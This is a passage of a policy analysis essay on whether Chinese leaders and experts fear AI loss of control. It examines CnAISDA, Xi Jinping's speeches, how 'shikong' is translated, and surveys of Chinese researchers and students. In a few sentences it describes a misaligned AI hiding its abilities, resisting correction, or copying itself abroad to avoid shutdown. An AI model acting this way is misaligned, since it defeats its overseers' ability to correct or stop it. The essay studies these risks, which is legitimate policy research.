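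The government backs CnAISDA. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and its main public champion, wrote that it had government support but didn't say from whom. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), became the first official to confirm this support publicly. He also praised Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law, which is a small sign that officials were listening to the experts.

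Government support has not given CnAISDA much power. It can represent China in meetings with foreign institutes, bring experts together and advise officials. At its launch it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, but some of its members do, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable of them. In his contribution to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), however, Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand a company's model before release or that its results automatically affect a regulator's decision.

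Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably backed them mainly to gain a place in global discussions. They infer the government's motive largely from CnAISDA's design. Its founders launched it abroad with an English-only website and gave it no duties at home that might slow Chinese companies. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. It also appeared just after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, when leaders were eager to use AI for economic growth.

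CnAISDA's launch document fits this explanation less well, because it addressed AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". By early 2025 a country could join the discussion without mentioning uncontrollable AI, as France and India had just done when they announced their own institutes. The experts wanted the document to mention these risks, and their backers in government evidently didn't mind.

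CnAISDA has since stayed close to its original role. In July 2025 it ran the World AI Conference's first plenary devoted to safety, where it released a revised set of voluntary company commitments that added a promise to take part in international dialogue. That autumn AI Frontiers still found no dedicated staff or budget at CnAISDA. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including foreign delegates and embassy officials. Yao told them that the main risks were misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute says that CnAISDA represents China, but mentions no new authority over Chinese developers.

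Two visitors to the same conference formed different impressions of how far the experts' concern had spread. Triolo thought Xi's remarks on safety there were groundbreaking and that foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" still meant security and control of information. He expected proposals about loss of control to make no progress, and thought cooperation against criminals and terrorists had better prospects. Triolo was mostly describing research institutes and Graylin was describing regulators and companies, so both could be right. Graylin's evidence matters more for the second premise, because regulators, unlike institutes, make decisions.

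That evidence may already be out of date. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator itself had flagged loss of control as a risk. Such a warning is better evidence of the Party-state's view than another CnAISDA meeting would be.

### What permission to speak is worth

Those who see China as a viable partner can argue that prominent Chinese scientists don't repeatedly say things in public that the Party dislikes. Logogram explains that sensible experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet decided. By this argument, years of warnings from Yao and Zeng show that leaders regard the subject as legitimate. The warnings also don't seem designed to fool foreigners, since most of the statements Logogram examined were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches to entirely Chinese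 audiences.

Sceptics can reply that the government loses almost nothing by letting scientists voice their worries. These scientists give foreigners someone credible to talk to and help China get into meetings that might otherwise exclude it. Officials can enjoy these benefits and ignore the scientists' advice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely, but much of the debate seems to have little influence on policy.

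The sceptics have the stronger argument. Leaders would probably let Yao speak if they shared his fear, if they shared it but cared more about growth, or if they merely found him useful. His freedom to speak therefore barely helps to distinguish the strong, low-priority and instrumental readings. It does count against a fourth possibility, that leaders think talk of uncontrollable AI is a foreign plot to slow China down. It would be more informative if Yao, Zeng and Xue all stopped mentioning *shikong* within a few months, because we could reasonably infer that somebody had told them to.

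Appointments are better evidence than permission because they give a person influence over policy. But Zhou Bowen's laboratory also builds advanced models, so officials had plenty of reasons unrelated to his views on catastrophe to put him in charge of standards.

### Following "early warning" to Xi

If leaders are listening to the scientists, the scientists' ideas should appear in official documents with the same meaning. "Early warning" is a promising idea to trace, because Yao, Xue and the other Venice signatories asked for early-warning thresholds in September 2024.

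CnAISDA took up the idea five months later. The English text of its launch document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The Chinese text proposes early warning (预警) about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The difference matters because a company would know from the thresholds when to stop.

In April 2025, at the study session where Zheng lectured, Xi called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". At the time, this was one of the most specific descriptions of AI safety measures in a high-level Chinese document. The ChinaTalk writer noticed that Xi's wording closely resembled CnAISDA's document, and concluded that the thinking of Yao and Xue was "finding resonance at the very top".

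That conclusion is plausible but overstated. China's Emergency Response Law of 2007, which covers natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, has a chapter on monitoring and early warning followed by one on emergency response. Officials could have applied this familiar formula to AI without reading anything by Yao. Xi's version also left out the thresholds and the catastrophic risks.

The scientists' influence is even harder to trace in detailed guidance. TC260 issued a guide to emergency response for AI in September 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it barely mentioned the risks of the most advanced systems. Xi spoke of early warning again in July 2026, in a speech that also mentioned loss of control, so the phrase has regained some of the meaning the scientists gave it, but not their threshold.

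Another of Xue's phrases meant something different when Xi used it. Xue was the lead author of a 2024 report that called AI safety a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits when one country prevents a disaster. In April 2025 Xi said that AI itself could be "an international public good", in a passage about helping poorer countries build up their technology. Similar wording can therefore make experts look more influential than they are.

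### A legal power to stop AI

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a much stronger measure. In an essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, he cited leading AI scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He argued that the State Council should have a legal "safety valve", a power to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. The power would be subject to strict conditions to prevent abuse.

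The proposal shows that the scientists' fear has spread to a senior lawyer, Zhou Hui, who is well placed to promote the proposal. He leads the group behind the Model AI Law, an expert draft that has gone through three versions since 2023 and would require licences for high-risk uses of AI. But the Model AI Law is not a government draft, and at least two other groups of scholars have written competing proposals. Zhou Hui sees the safety valve as a step to take after China passes a comprehensive AI law, and he admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs one now. The government had not published its own draft when Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reviewed the subject in 2026.

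Officials have moved closer to controlling the release of AI models. After a State Council meeting in June 2026 called for better AI testing and certification, Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) predicted that Beijing would start to decide which models companies could release. Such a system could keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, but it wouldn't necessarily give the State Council the power Zhou Hui wants it to have, which is to stop a laboratory from building one.

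The lack of a Chinese law is weaker evidence of indifference than it would be in a country where companies can easily challenge the government in court. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share listing of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was to begin. Beijing could probably stop an AI project just as abruptly, even without a law providing for it. An official draft containing the power Zhou Hui proposed would still be strong evidence that the scientists had persuaded someone, because the government would be publicly preparing to halt an industry it badly wants to grow.

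## Reading what Chinese leaders and diplomats say about loss of control

Zhou Hui's safety valve is still only a scholar's proposal, but Xi Jinping has begun to talk in public about the danger it addresses. On 17 July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, and near the end of his keynote speech he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Nobody in the Party-state outranks Xi, so his remark is much better evidence for the second premise than any statement signed by scientists. But it is one clause in a long speech about growth, openness and China's place in the world, and people who quote it in English often read more into it than the Chinese supports.

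The table lists Xi's speeches first, followed by a Central Committee decision and the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic document that Xi announced for other governments to read.

| Text | Chinese wording | Most plausible meaning | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi in Shanghai, 17 July 2026 | 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 (the more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control) | AI systems may behave in ways that people can't predict or stop | AI development as a whole may outrun the regulators |
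| Xi to scientists, 8 July 2026 | "双刃剑"效应日益显现 (the "double-edged sword" effect is increasingly apparent) | AI and other new technologies are already doing harm as well as good | Almost any harm, including fraud and lost jobs |
| Xi to the Politburo, 30 January 2026 | 前瞻应对技术失控 (prepare in advance for technology going out of control) | Any powerful new technology may escape control | AI above all, since AI-driven robots were on the agenda |
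| Central Committee, July 2024 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 (establish a system to regulate AI *anquan*) | The state should guard against large-scale dangers from AI | Cybersecurity, privacy and employment |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 (ensure that AI always remains under human control) | People should keep the final say over AI systems | Limits on autonomous weapons |

### Xi's three speeches

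In his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must hold it to a good direction, the more precisely they must judge the extent of regulation, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control (*shikong*). The official English version of this sentence opens with "With AI advancing at a staggering speed" and loses the idea that the need for safeguards grows with the speed. That idea favours the strong reading. But Xi took the speed for granted and didn't suggest reducing it, and his call to judge the extent of regulation precisely is partly a warning against regulating too much.

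Xi had already used the word *shikong* in January, at a Politburo study session on "future industries". In the full Chinese text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), he told officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, including technology going out of control, breakdowns in ethics and misuse of data. The industries he named included quantum technology, biomanufacturing, fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces and AI-driven robots, so he wasn't talking about AI in particular. In the same sentence, he said that industry needs freedom (放得活) as well as proper management, and called for a good environment for innovation. Quoting only the part about *shikong* makes his advice about regulating for growth look like a plain warning.

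The January session also shows how much an official summary can leave out. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a Washington think tank's bilingual copy of the Xinhua summary, has only "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险) at this point. The Party journal *Qiushi* published the full remarks under Xi's name four months later, on 1 June, as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026). Li Lecheng (2026) introduced the article in the *People's Daily* that same day, in *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*, and began with Xi's call for breakthroughs in these industries. Because official summaries can omit this much, the lack of any mention of loss of control in the summary of the April 2025 session, at which Zheng Nanning lectured, is very weak evidence that nobody there discussed it.

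Nine days before the Shanghai speech, Xi addressed China's leading scientists in Beijing. According to the full text in Hubei Daily (2026), he told them that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent. Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omits this remark, so foreigners who relied on it would have missed Xi's most worried comment about AI that day.

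Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reads the remark as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That is a fair reading of "increasingly apparent", but Xi didn't say which harms he meant. He asked for safe and controllable (安全可控) technology, didn't use the term *shikong* (loss of control), and put ethics and safety last among his six points. He also called AI a double-edged sword, as China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had done in the Security Council three years earlier.

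### What the Central Committee asked for in 2024

The Central Committee issued its July 2024 decision at its Third Plenum. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) called the decision Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took the fears of AI "doomers" seriously, and said the clause on AI *anquan* referred to the technology's potential to endanger humans. The clause is twelve characters long and mentions neither humans nor control. The magazine's case depends on the clause's placement beside biohazards and natural disasters. Sheehan relied on the same placement but was more cautious about which dangers the Party meant.

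Party writers' later explanations of the decision are better evidence than the clause itself. According to Sheehan, an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models to be safe and controllable. At least one official outlet therefore linked the clause to the most capable AI systems. The Economist also quotes a study guide for Party officials, which Xi reportedly edited himself. The guide told officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and to regulate before harm occurs.

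The guide's statement that AI would determine "the fate of all mankind" is weaker evidence than the sentence about giving up some growth, which at least mentions a cost. The phrase sounds like a warning of extinction, but the 2023 Initiative had already opened by linking AI governance to the fate of all humanity, and the Party uses similar language about many global issues.

### The premier, a vice-premier and the envoys

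Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second to Xi, gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2025. *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (Wang, 2025) describes his theme as AI serving global development and human wellbeing. Li said that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development with security, and he proposed a new international organisation for AI. He acknowledged the risks, but his remarks are weak evidence that he fears losing control of AI, since a politician who worried only about fraud or unemployment could have made them.

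At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, compared AI to a car on an expressway and said that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Ding was calling for brakes, and Western writers often quote him for that, but the driver in his comparison wants them in order to go fast. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries could become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. That warning is more useful to supporters of cooperation, because Ding was describing the race itself as a source of risk.

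At the UN Security Council in July 2023, China's envoy Zhang Jun said that humans must be able to halt AI at critical moments. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu repeated the principle of human control there in September 2025. Both spoke in debates about international peace and security, where "control" often means that a person, not a machine, decides whether to fire a weapon.

Neither statement should be reported as a Politburo decision. A diplomat delivers a position that the foreign ministry has approved, and the ministry doesn't regulate AI companies or decide how fast they build. Zhang spoke three months before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, so his statement was an early sign that such ideas were circulating in the government. By the time Ma spoke, human control was Xi's established line and any Chinese diplomat would have repeated it, so his speech adds almost no evidence.

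### Three Chinese expressions that become "control"

The official English version of Xi's Shanghai speech uses "control" or "controllable" four times. These translate three different Chinese expressions, only one of which is *shikong*.

*Kekong* (可控), or "controllable", is the oldest and vaguest of the three, and it accounts for two of the four uses. In Stanford DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A censored chatbot that runs on Chinese chips behind a good firewall is *kekong* in all these senses, even if its developers don't know whether they could control a more powerful version.

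"Under human control" (处于人类控制之下) is more specific because it identifies who should be in charge. It rules out both a model that evades shutdown and a weapon that chooses its own targets. Arcesati found a third possible meaning in an essay that *Qiushi* published the day before Xi spoke. She writes that the essay, taken at face value, suggests the Party is leaning towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. On that definition, people could lose control by relying too much on machines, even if no machine resisted them.

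*Shikong* (失控) is the most direct expression of fear because it describes a failure. Xi had already dealt separately with abuse and malicious use (滥用恶用) in the speech, so he presumably meant something different by *shikong*. But the word is ordinary, and Chinese speakers also use it for skidding cars and runaway prices. It applies equally to a system that deceives its developers and one that malfunctions.

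People who quote only a translation can't see these differences, and they may draw conclusions from a translator's choice of words. In the official version of the speech, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms help to make decisions. The newsletter Sinocism's version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety" for the same Chinese word, *anquan*.

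### Does Xi worry about AI that resists its makers?

Western researchers who fear loss of control mostly worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A badly aligned system might hide its abilities or resist correction because that helps it reach some other goal. The specialists in the DigiChina forum disagreed about how far Xi's speech reflects this worry.

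Arcesati found Xi's explicit reference to *shikong* new and interesting. It was his first known use of the word about AI, and she took it to mean the risk of AI systems going wrong. But neither the speech nor other policy signals convinced her that China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it.

Arcesati's best clue that Chinese leaders might have loss of control in mind is Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise inside the technology, for example because engineers can't explain or predict what a model does. Secondary risks come from its use and its effects on society, such as job losses. The standards committee TC260 classifies AI risks with the same two terms, so Xi's speechwriters were probably borrowing from technical policy. Arcesati thinks the distinction could reflect growing worry about design flaws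 and unpredictable behaviour in models. A model that schemes against its developers would be an inherent risk, but so would one that invents facts or is easy to hack. The phrase shows that someone near Xi knows danger can come from the model as well as from its users, but not that Xi expects models to resist their makers.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group puts more weight on where Xi placed the phrase. She writes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a list, and she calls its new prominence a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". The Shanghai speech supports her, since safety was the second of Xi's four points. The speech to scientists, which she also cites, is weaker evidence because safety came last.

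Lu connects the change with the progress of Chinese AI. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant problem. As the models catch up, the danger gets closer, and China also has more reason to reassure foreign customers and governments. Either motive could have led Xi to start talking about safety at about this time, so we can't tell from the timing which one did. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

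Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China concluded that regulation had moved up the government's agenda. She expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. She didn't discuss alignment, but those measures would reduce the danger from a model that resists its makers, even if officials were mainly worried about hackers.

Graylin and colleagues report that a leading AI safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me". The remark makes Xi sound much closer to Western researchers. It reasonably describes a few sentences of his speech, but the researcher would be very unlikely to write the rest.

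### The rest of the Shanghai speech

Xi first called AI a new engine of the world economy and urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open-source technology and sharing. This fits awkwardly with his second point, on human control, because nobody can take back an open-weight model once it has been released. At the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot presented what it described as the world's biggest open model.

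Even in the paragraph on safety, Xi was also asking for an end to American restrictions on chips and technology. Immediately after saying that AI must always remain under human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He didn't name the United States, but Chinese officials regularly use this language to criticise those restrictions.

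Xi also presented China as the champion of countries that lack advanced AI. He warned against a "new historical injustice" and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He offered cooperation centres to regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries.

The centrepiece was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its members reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. No major Western democracy has joined. Graylin describes its agenda as training, computing power and data for developing countries. This work is useful, but it doesn't include checking whether operators can control the most advanced models.

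Observers disagree about what China wants from WAICO. Some think Beijing is trying to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the United Nations can agree on anything binding. The UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that month. Others think WAICO complements the UN's plans to help poorer countries. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about the organisation's actual programme. Schaefer sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States, and notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful.

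Journalists mostly wrote about these parts of the speech. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) and Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026) both described a challenge to American dominance. Semafor reported that the challenge would come through open models and didn't mention loss of control. Ng and Chan (2026) chose a friendlier headline, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. A reader who relied on Semafor would think Xi had no fear of uncontrollable AI, but quoting only the phrase "forestall loss of control" would wrongly suggest that he had come to Shanghai to talk about it.

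### What each reading makes of the mixture

On the strong reading, Xi raised loss of control because he fears it, and the rest of what he said is what any Chinese leader would say at a trade and diplomatic event. Supporters of this reading have to explain why a frightened leader would encourage companies to publish open models. They can answer that today's open models aren't dangerous enough to ban. If so, we would expect Beijing to start blocking the release of some Chinese models as they become more capable. Reports that month that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models seem to fit, but Arcesati points out that the motive could equally be to stop technology from leaking abroad.

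The low-priority reading fits the speech best. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and a government can take all of his safety measures while its companies keep building. Schaefer qualifies this reading in Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), arguing that Xi puts stability ahead of near-term gains and cares more about AI's long-term development than about a sprint to build the most advanced model. A government with those priorities might well delay a dangerous release, but it would do so to protect social stability and might see no reason to accept a limit that Washington had asked for.

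On the instrumental reading, Xi talked about safety to make China look like a responsible leader, recruit members for WAICO and make American restrictions look bad. The Shanghai speech fits this reading quite well. The January remarks fit it much less well, because Xi made them in Chinese to the Politburo, where he would have had little reason to mention *shikong* only to impress foreigners, and the first official summary omitted the reference.

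Suppose Xi had a 40% chance of mentioning *shikong* at such a meeting if he was sincerely but mildly worried (the low-priority reading), and a 20% chance if his concern was mostly for show (the instrumental reading). The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a reader who initially thought the two readings equally likely should now give the low-priority one about 67%. The ratio shouldn't be much higher, because Xi was speaking about technology in general and *Qiushi* eventually published the remark.

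This evidence does little to show whether the low-priority reading or the strong one is correct. Xi would probably have called for measures against loss of control under either reading, and he didn't say in any of the three speeches what China would give up to prevent it.

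## Correcting for which Chinese voices Western readers hear

Anyone can read Xi's main speeches in full, but foreigners hear from only a small, non-random sample of China's AI experts. To reach an American reader, a Chinese expert usually has to speak English or find a translator, be invited to an international meeting, get permission to travel, and avoid saying anything that censors would delete. A foreign writer must then decide to quote them. Some of these filters make fear of losing control of AI look more common in China than it is, and others make it look less common.

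### From the expert to the reader

The language barrier can hide Chinese fears about AI from Western readers. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about AI's risks. Logogram calls this belief silly and describes it as common among people who don't read Chinese. Zhang Bo, who helped found Chinese AI research in the 1970s, has warned in Chinese that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, so a reader who relies on those would miss his warning.

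Invitations have the opposite effect, because organisers of safety dialogues look for people who care about safety. The state also has a say in who attends. In *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) recalls that Chinese authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta. The case had nothing to do with safety, but founders can see from it that travelling abroad depends on official goodwill. Travel limits probably matter less for scientists, who can join by video, as three did for the Venice meeting.

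Censors seem to allow discussion of uncontrollable AI more readily than discussion of the politics around it. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, draws on more than 60 mainland media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI. The summaries were urgent and credible, but they often avoided US–China competition and Party control. If experts face the same limits, they can say that AI might escape human control but can't easily say that China's own race to develop it is making this more likely. Their public statements would then be a better guide to what they fear than to what they think China should give up.

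Selective quotation can mislead readers even when the translation is accurate. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In 2025 he said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear, meaning that China should speed up defences rather than slow down AI. A writer can make Huang sound like a supporter or an opponent of a pause by mentioning only one of these. When Zhang Bo said in 2022 that "we have already lost control", he was talking about how unreliable the neural networks of the time were, but quoted alone, the remark sounds like an announcement of disaster.

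A reader of MIRI's collection of encouraging Chinese statements can't learn from it how many Chinese experts disagree with them.

### Why 20 signatures reveal so little

Suppose that China has 1,000 senior AI experts, and that either 50 or 500 of them are gravely worried about losing control of AI. The organisers of a dialogue want to fill 20 seats with worried experts. This is easy if 500 are worried, and it isn't much harder if only 50 are, because the organisers then need four in ten of them to accept and can offer a few days in Venice with Turing Award winners.

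| | 5% are worried | 50% are worried |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts in China | 50 | 500 |
| Worried experts at the dialogue | 20 | 20 |
| Average number in a random sample of 20 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose the organisers would be certain to fill the seats if half the experts were worried, and would have a 90% chance if one in twenty were. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1. After reading a statement with 20 signatures, someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance that half the experts are worried from 50% to about 53%.

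A random sample of 20 would be far more informative. Finding even six worried experts in it would be about 150 times more likely if half of all experts were worried than if 5% were.

A few people supplied many of the IDAIS signatures, which is weak evidence that the group of worried experts is small. Organisers with hundreds to choose from could have found more new names, though they may simply have wanted the same people back.

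### What researchers said when somebody asked them

Surveys avoid some of these filters, although none of those below randomly sampled senior Chinese experts. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) comes closest. Zeng Yi, who wrote it with a colleague, is a prominent signatory. The paper reports 1,032 valid answers to an online questionnaire that the researchers shared on the messaging service WeChat between May and July 2021. About 68% of respondents thought that AI at or above human level would pose a risk to human existence. When an open question asked what the risks were, people most often mentioned problems caused by AI being uncontrollable.

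Fewer than a third of the respondents worked in AI, but the sample included 63 experts with honours such as fellowships of China's main computing and AI societies. About 72% of these experts saw an existential risk. This is the best evidence that the fear extends well beyond the people who sign statements, but it is imperfect. People interested in the subject were more likely to answer, and someone who thinks the chance of disaster is tiny can agree that a risk exists. About 79% of the honoured experts also thought people should develop such AI, so most of them evidently didn't see the danger as a reason to stop.

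Zeng's centre, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, ran another online survey just after the pause letter appeared. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports 566 responses by 4 April. About 33% supported a six-month pause of some kind, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it wouldn't work. Zeng had signed the letter, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition. About 91% of respondents wanted mandatory ethics and safety frameworks for large models used in social services, as did 81% of those who worked on large models. This matches Chinese officials' usual offer of more regulation without a slowdown.

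International surveys reach more researchers but are less informative about China. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The median respondent with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. But Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea, and on a separate question about whether human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, the Asian and North American medians were both 5%, so the gap doesn't show that Chinese researchers are twice as worried.

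An earlier survey in the same series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), did report results for China separately. Respondents with Chinese undergraduate degrees expected human-level AI in 28 years, and Americans expected it in 76. But many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia. Zeng and Sun recruited inside China, and their respondents expected such AI somewhat later than foreign researchers did. The two surveys give opposite impressions of Chinese expectations, perhaps because one reached people who publish at international conferences and the other reached people on WeChat.

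*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 researchers around the world to name the one thing that worried them most. Of those who answered this question, about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. These figures leave out anyone who fears losing control of AI but worries more about something else, such as fraud. Roughly 300 respondents worked in China, but the published results don't show their answers separately, and the questionnaire was only in English.

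### Students and the public

Students at China's two most prestigious universities were much less worried than Zeng and Sun's experts. In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, through online forums open only to current students. Only 17% thought AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans also put AI last in a similar survey, so this ranking isn't unique to China.

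About 85% of the same students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% rejected the idea that AI would be developed safely without US–China cooperation. Both answers match official policy, and the students had to give their WeChat IDs to collect a small payment, so some may have been cautious. But they also chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the most worrying risk from AI, an answer that a frightened student would avoid giving a stranger in Beijing. Corvino later wrote in an online discussion that the students he met didn't seem at all worried about filling in the survey.

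Polls of the general public show even more optimism. In a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. China's state news agency, Xinhua, promoted this figure to foreigners in *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026). However, respondents were comparing benefits with risks, so someone who thinks both are enormous can still count as an optimist.

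The nine-country survey *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured views of AI's benefits and risks separately. On a scale from 1 to 7, its Chinese respondents averaged 5.2 for agreement with statements about benefits and 4.6 for statements about risks, both above the midpoint of 4. They agreed more strongly, at 5.5, that machines must never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* adds that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who rushes to learn AI tools may be excited about them or terrified of being left behind.

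### What founders don't say

Chinese entrepreneurs rarely talk about AI as a danger to humanity. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor from China describes the country's AI companies as "very application oriented" and says they just want to make money. The professor also brings up the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, on the social network Weibo, and says people there think it is impossible or years away.

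Wang has a different explanation for the founders' silence. She thinks they have learned to leave the big questions to the state, partly by watching Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely vanish from public view for years after he criticised financial regulators. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek seldom gives interviews, and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree always says he builds humanoids because it makes money. Readers therefore might not be able to tell from an interview whether a founder worries about uncontrollable AI.

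Some Chinese executives have become bolder about AI's benefits. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* describes a 2025 speech on artificial superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as a breakthrough because a major Chinese company was offering its own grand vision of the future. The essayist had just spent five weeks among Chinese start-ups and felt that AI was "everywhere, but also nowhere real". If founders feel free to share their ambitions for AI but not to warn about it, foreigners will miss their doubts.

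### Control, consent or confidence

Wang argues that China's AI debate is quiet because the state controls it, not because the public consents. Censors have removed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticised a planned national cyber-identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. The government has also crushed the independent groups that might turn private worries about AI into public pressure, as unions, parents and digital rights organisations do in the United States.

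She is right that a favourable poll doesn't amount to consent. But her examples concern surveillance, foreign technology and creative work, and don't show that censors suppress fear of *shikong*. *China Daily* published an interview, conducted by a *People's Daily* commentator, in which Zeng Yi argued for caution about superintelligence. Wang says that people can discuss job losses and scams. Experts can also criticise how officials are promoting AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* cites a Peking University economist who complained that some local governments now regard traditional industries as outdated.

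Some Chinese people may sincerely feel little fear of AI because they believe the state could stop a rogue system, rather than because of censorship or enthusiasm. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many in China, where the state could respond to a rogue system by cutting its power, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. People who believe this may be wrong, since a capable system might copy itself abroad before anyone shut it down.

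Political pressure can lead Chinese experts to hide fear of AI or to feign it, depending on the official line. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September 2026 Chinese state media called American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook", which gave experts who privately wanted a slowdown a good reason to keep quiet. But Xi has now called for measures against loss of control, so even experts who have never thought about the subject have a good reason to mention it. Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts talk about safety to look like farsighted members of a global elite, and finds this more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Huang is hard to dismiss this way, since he was already writing in 2015 about machines that surpass humans.

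### When a worried few are enough

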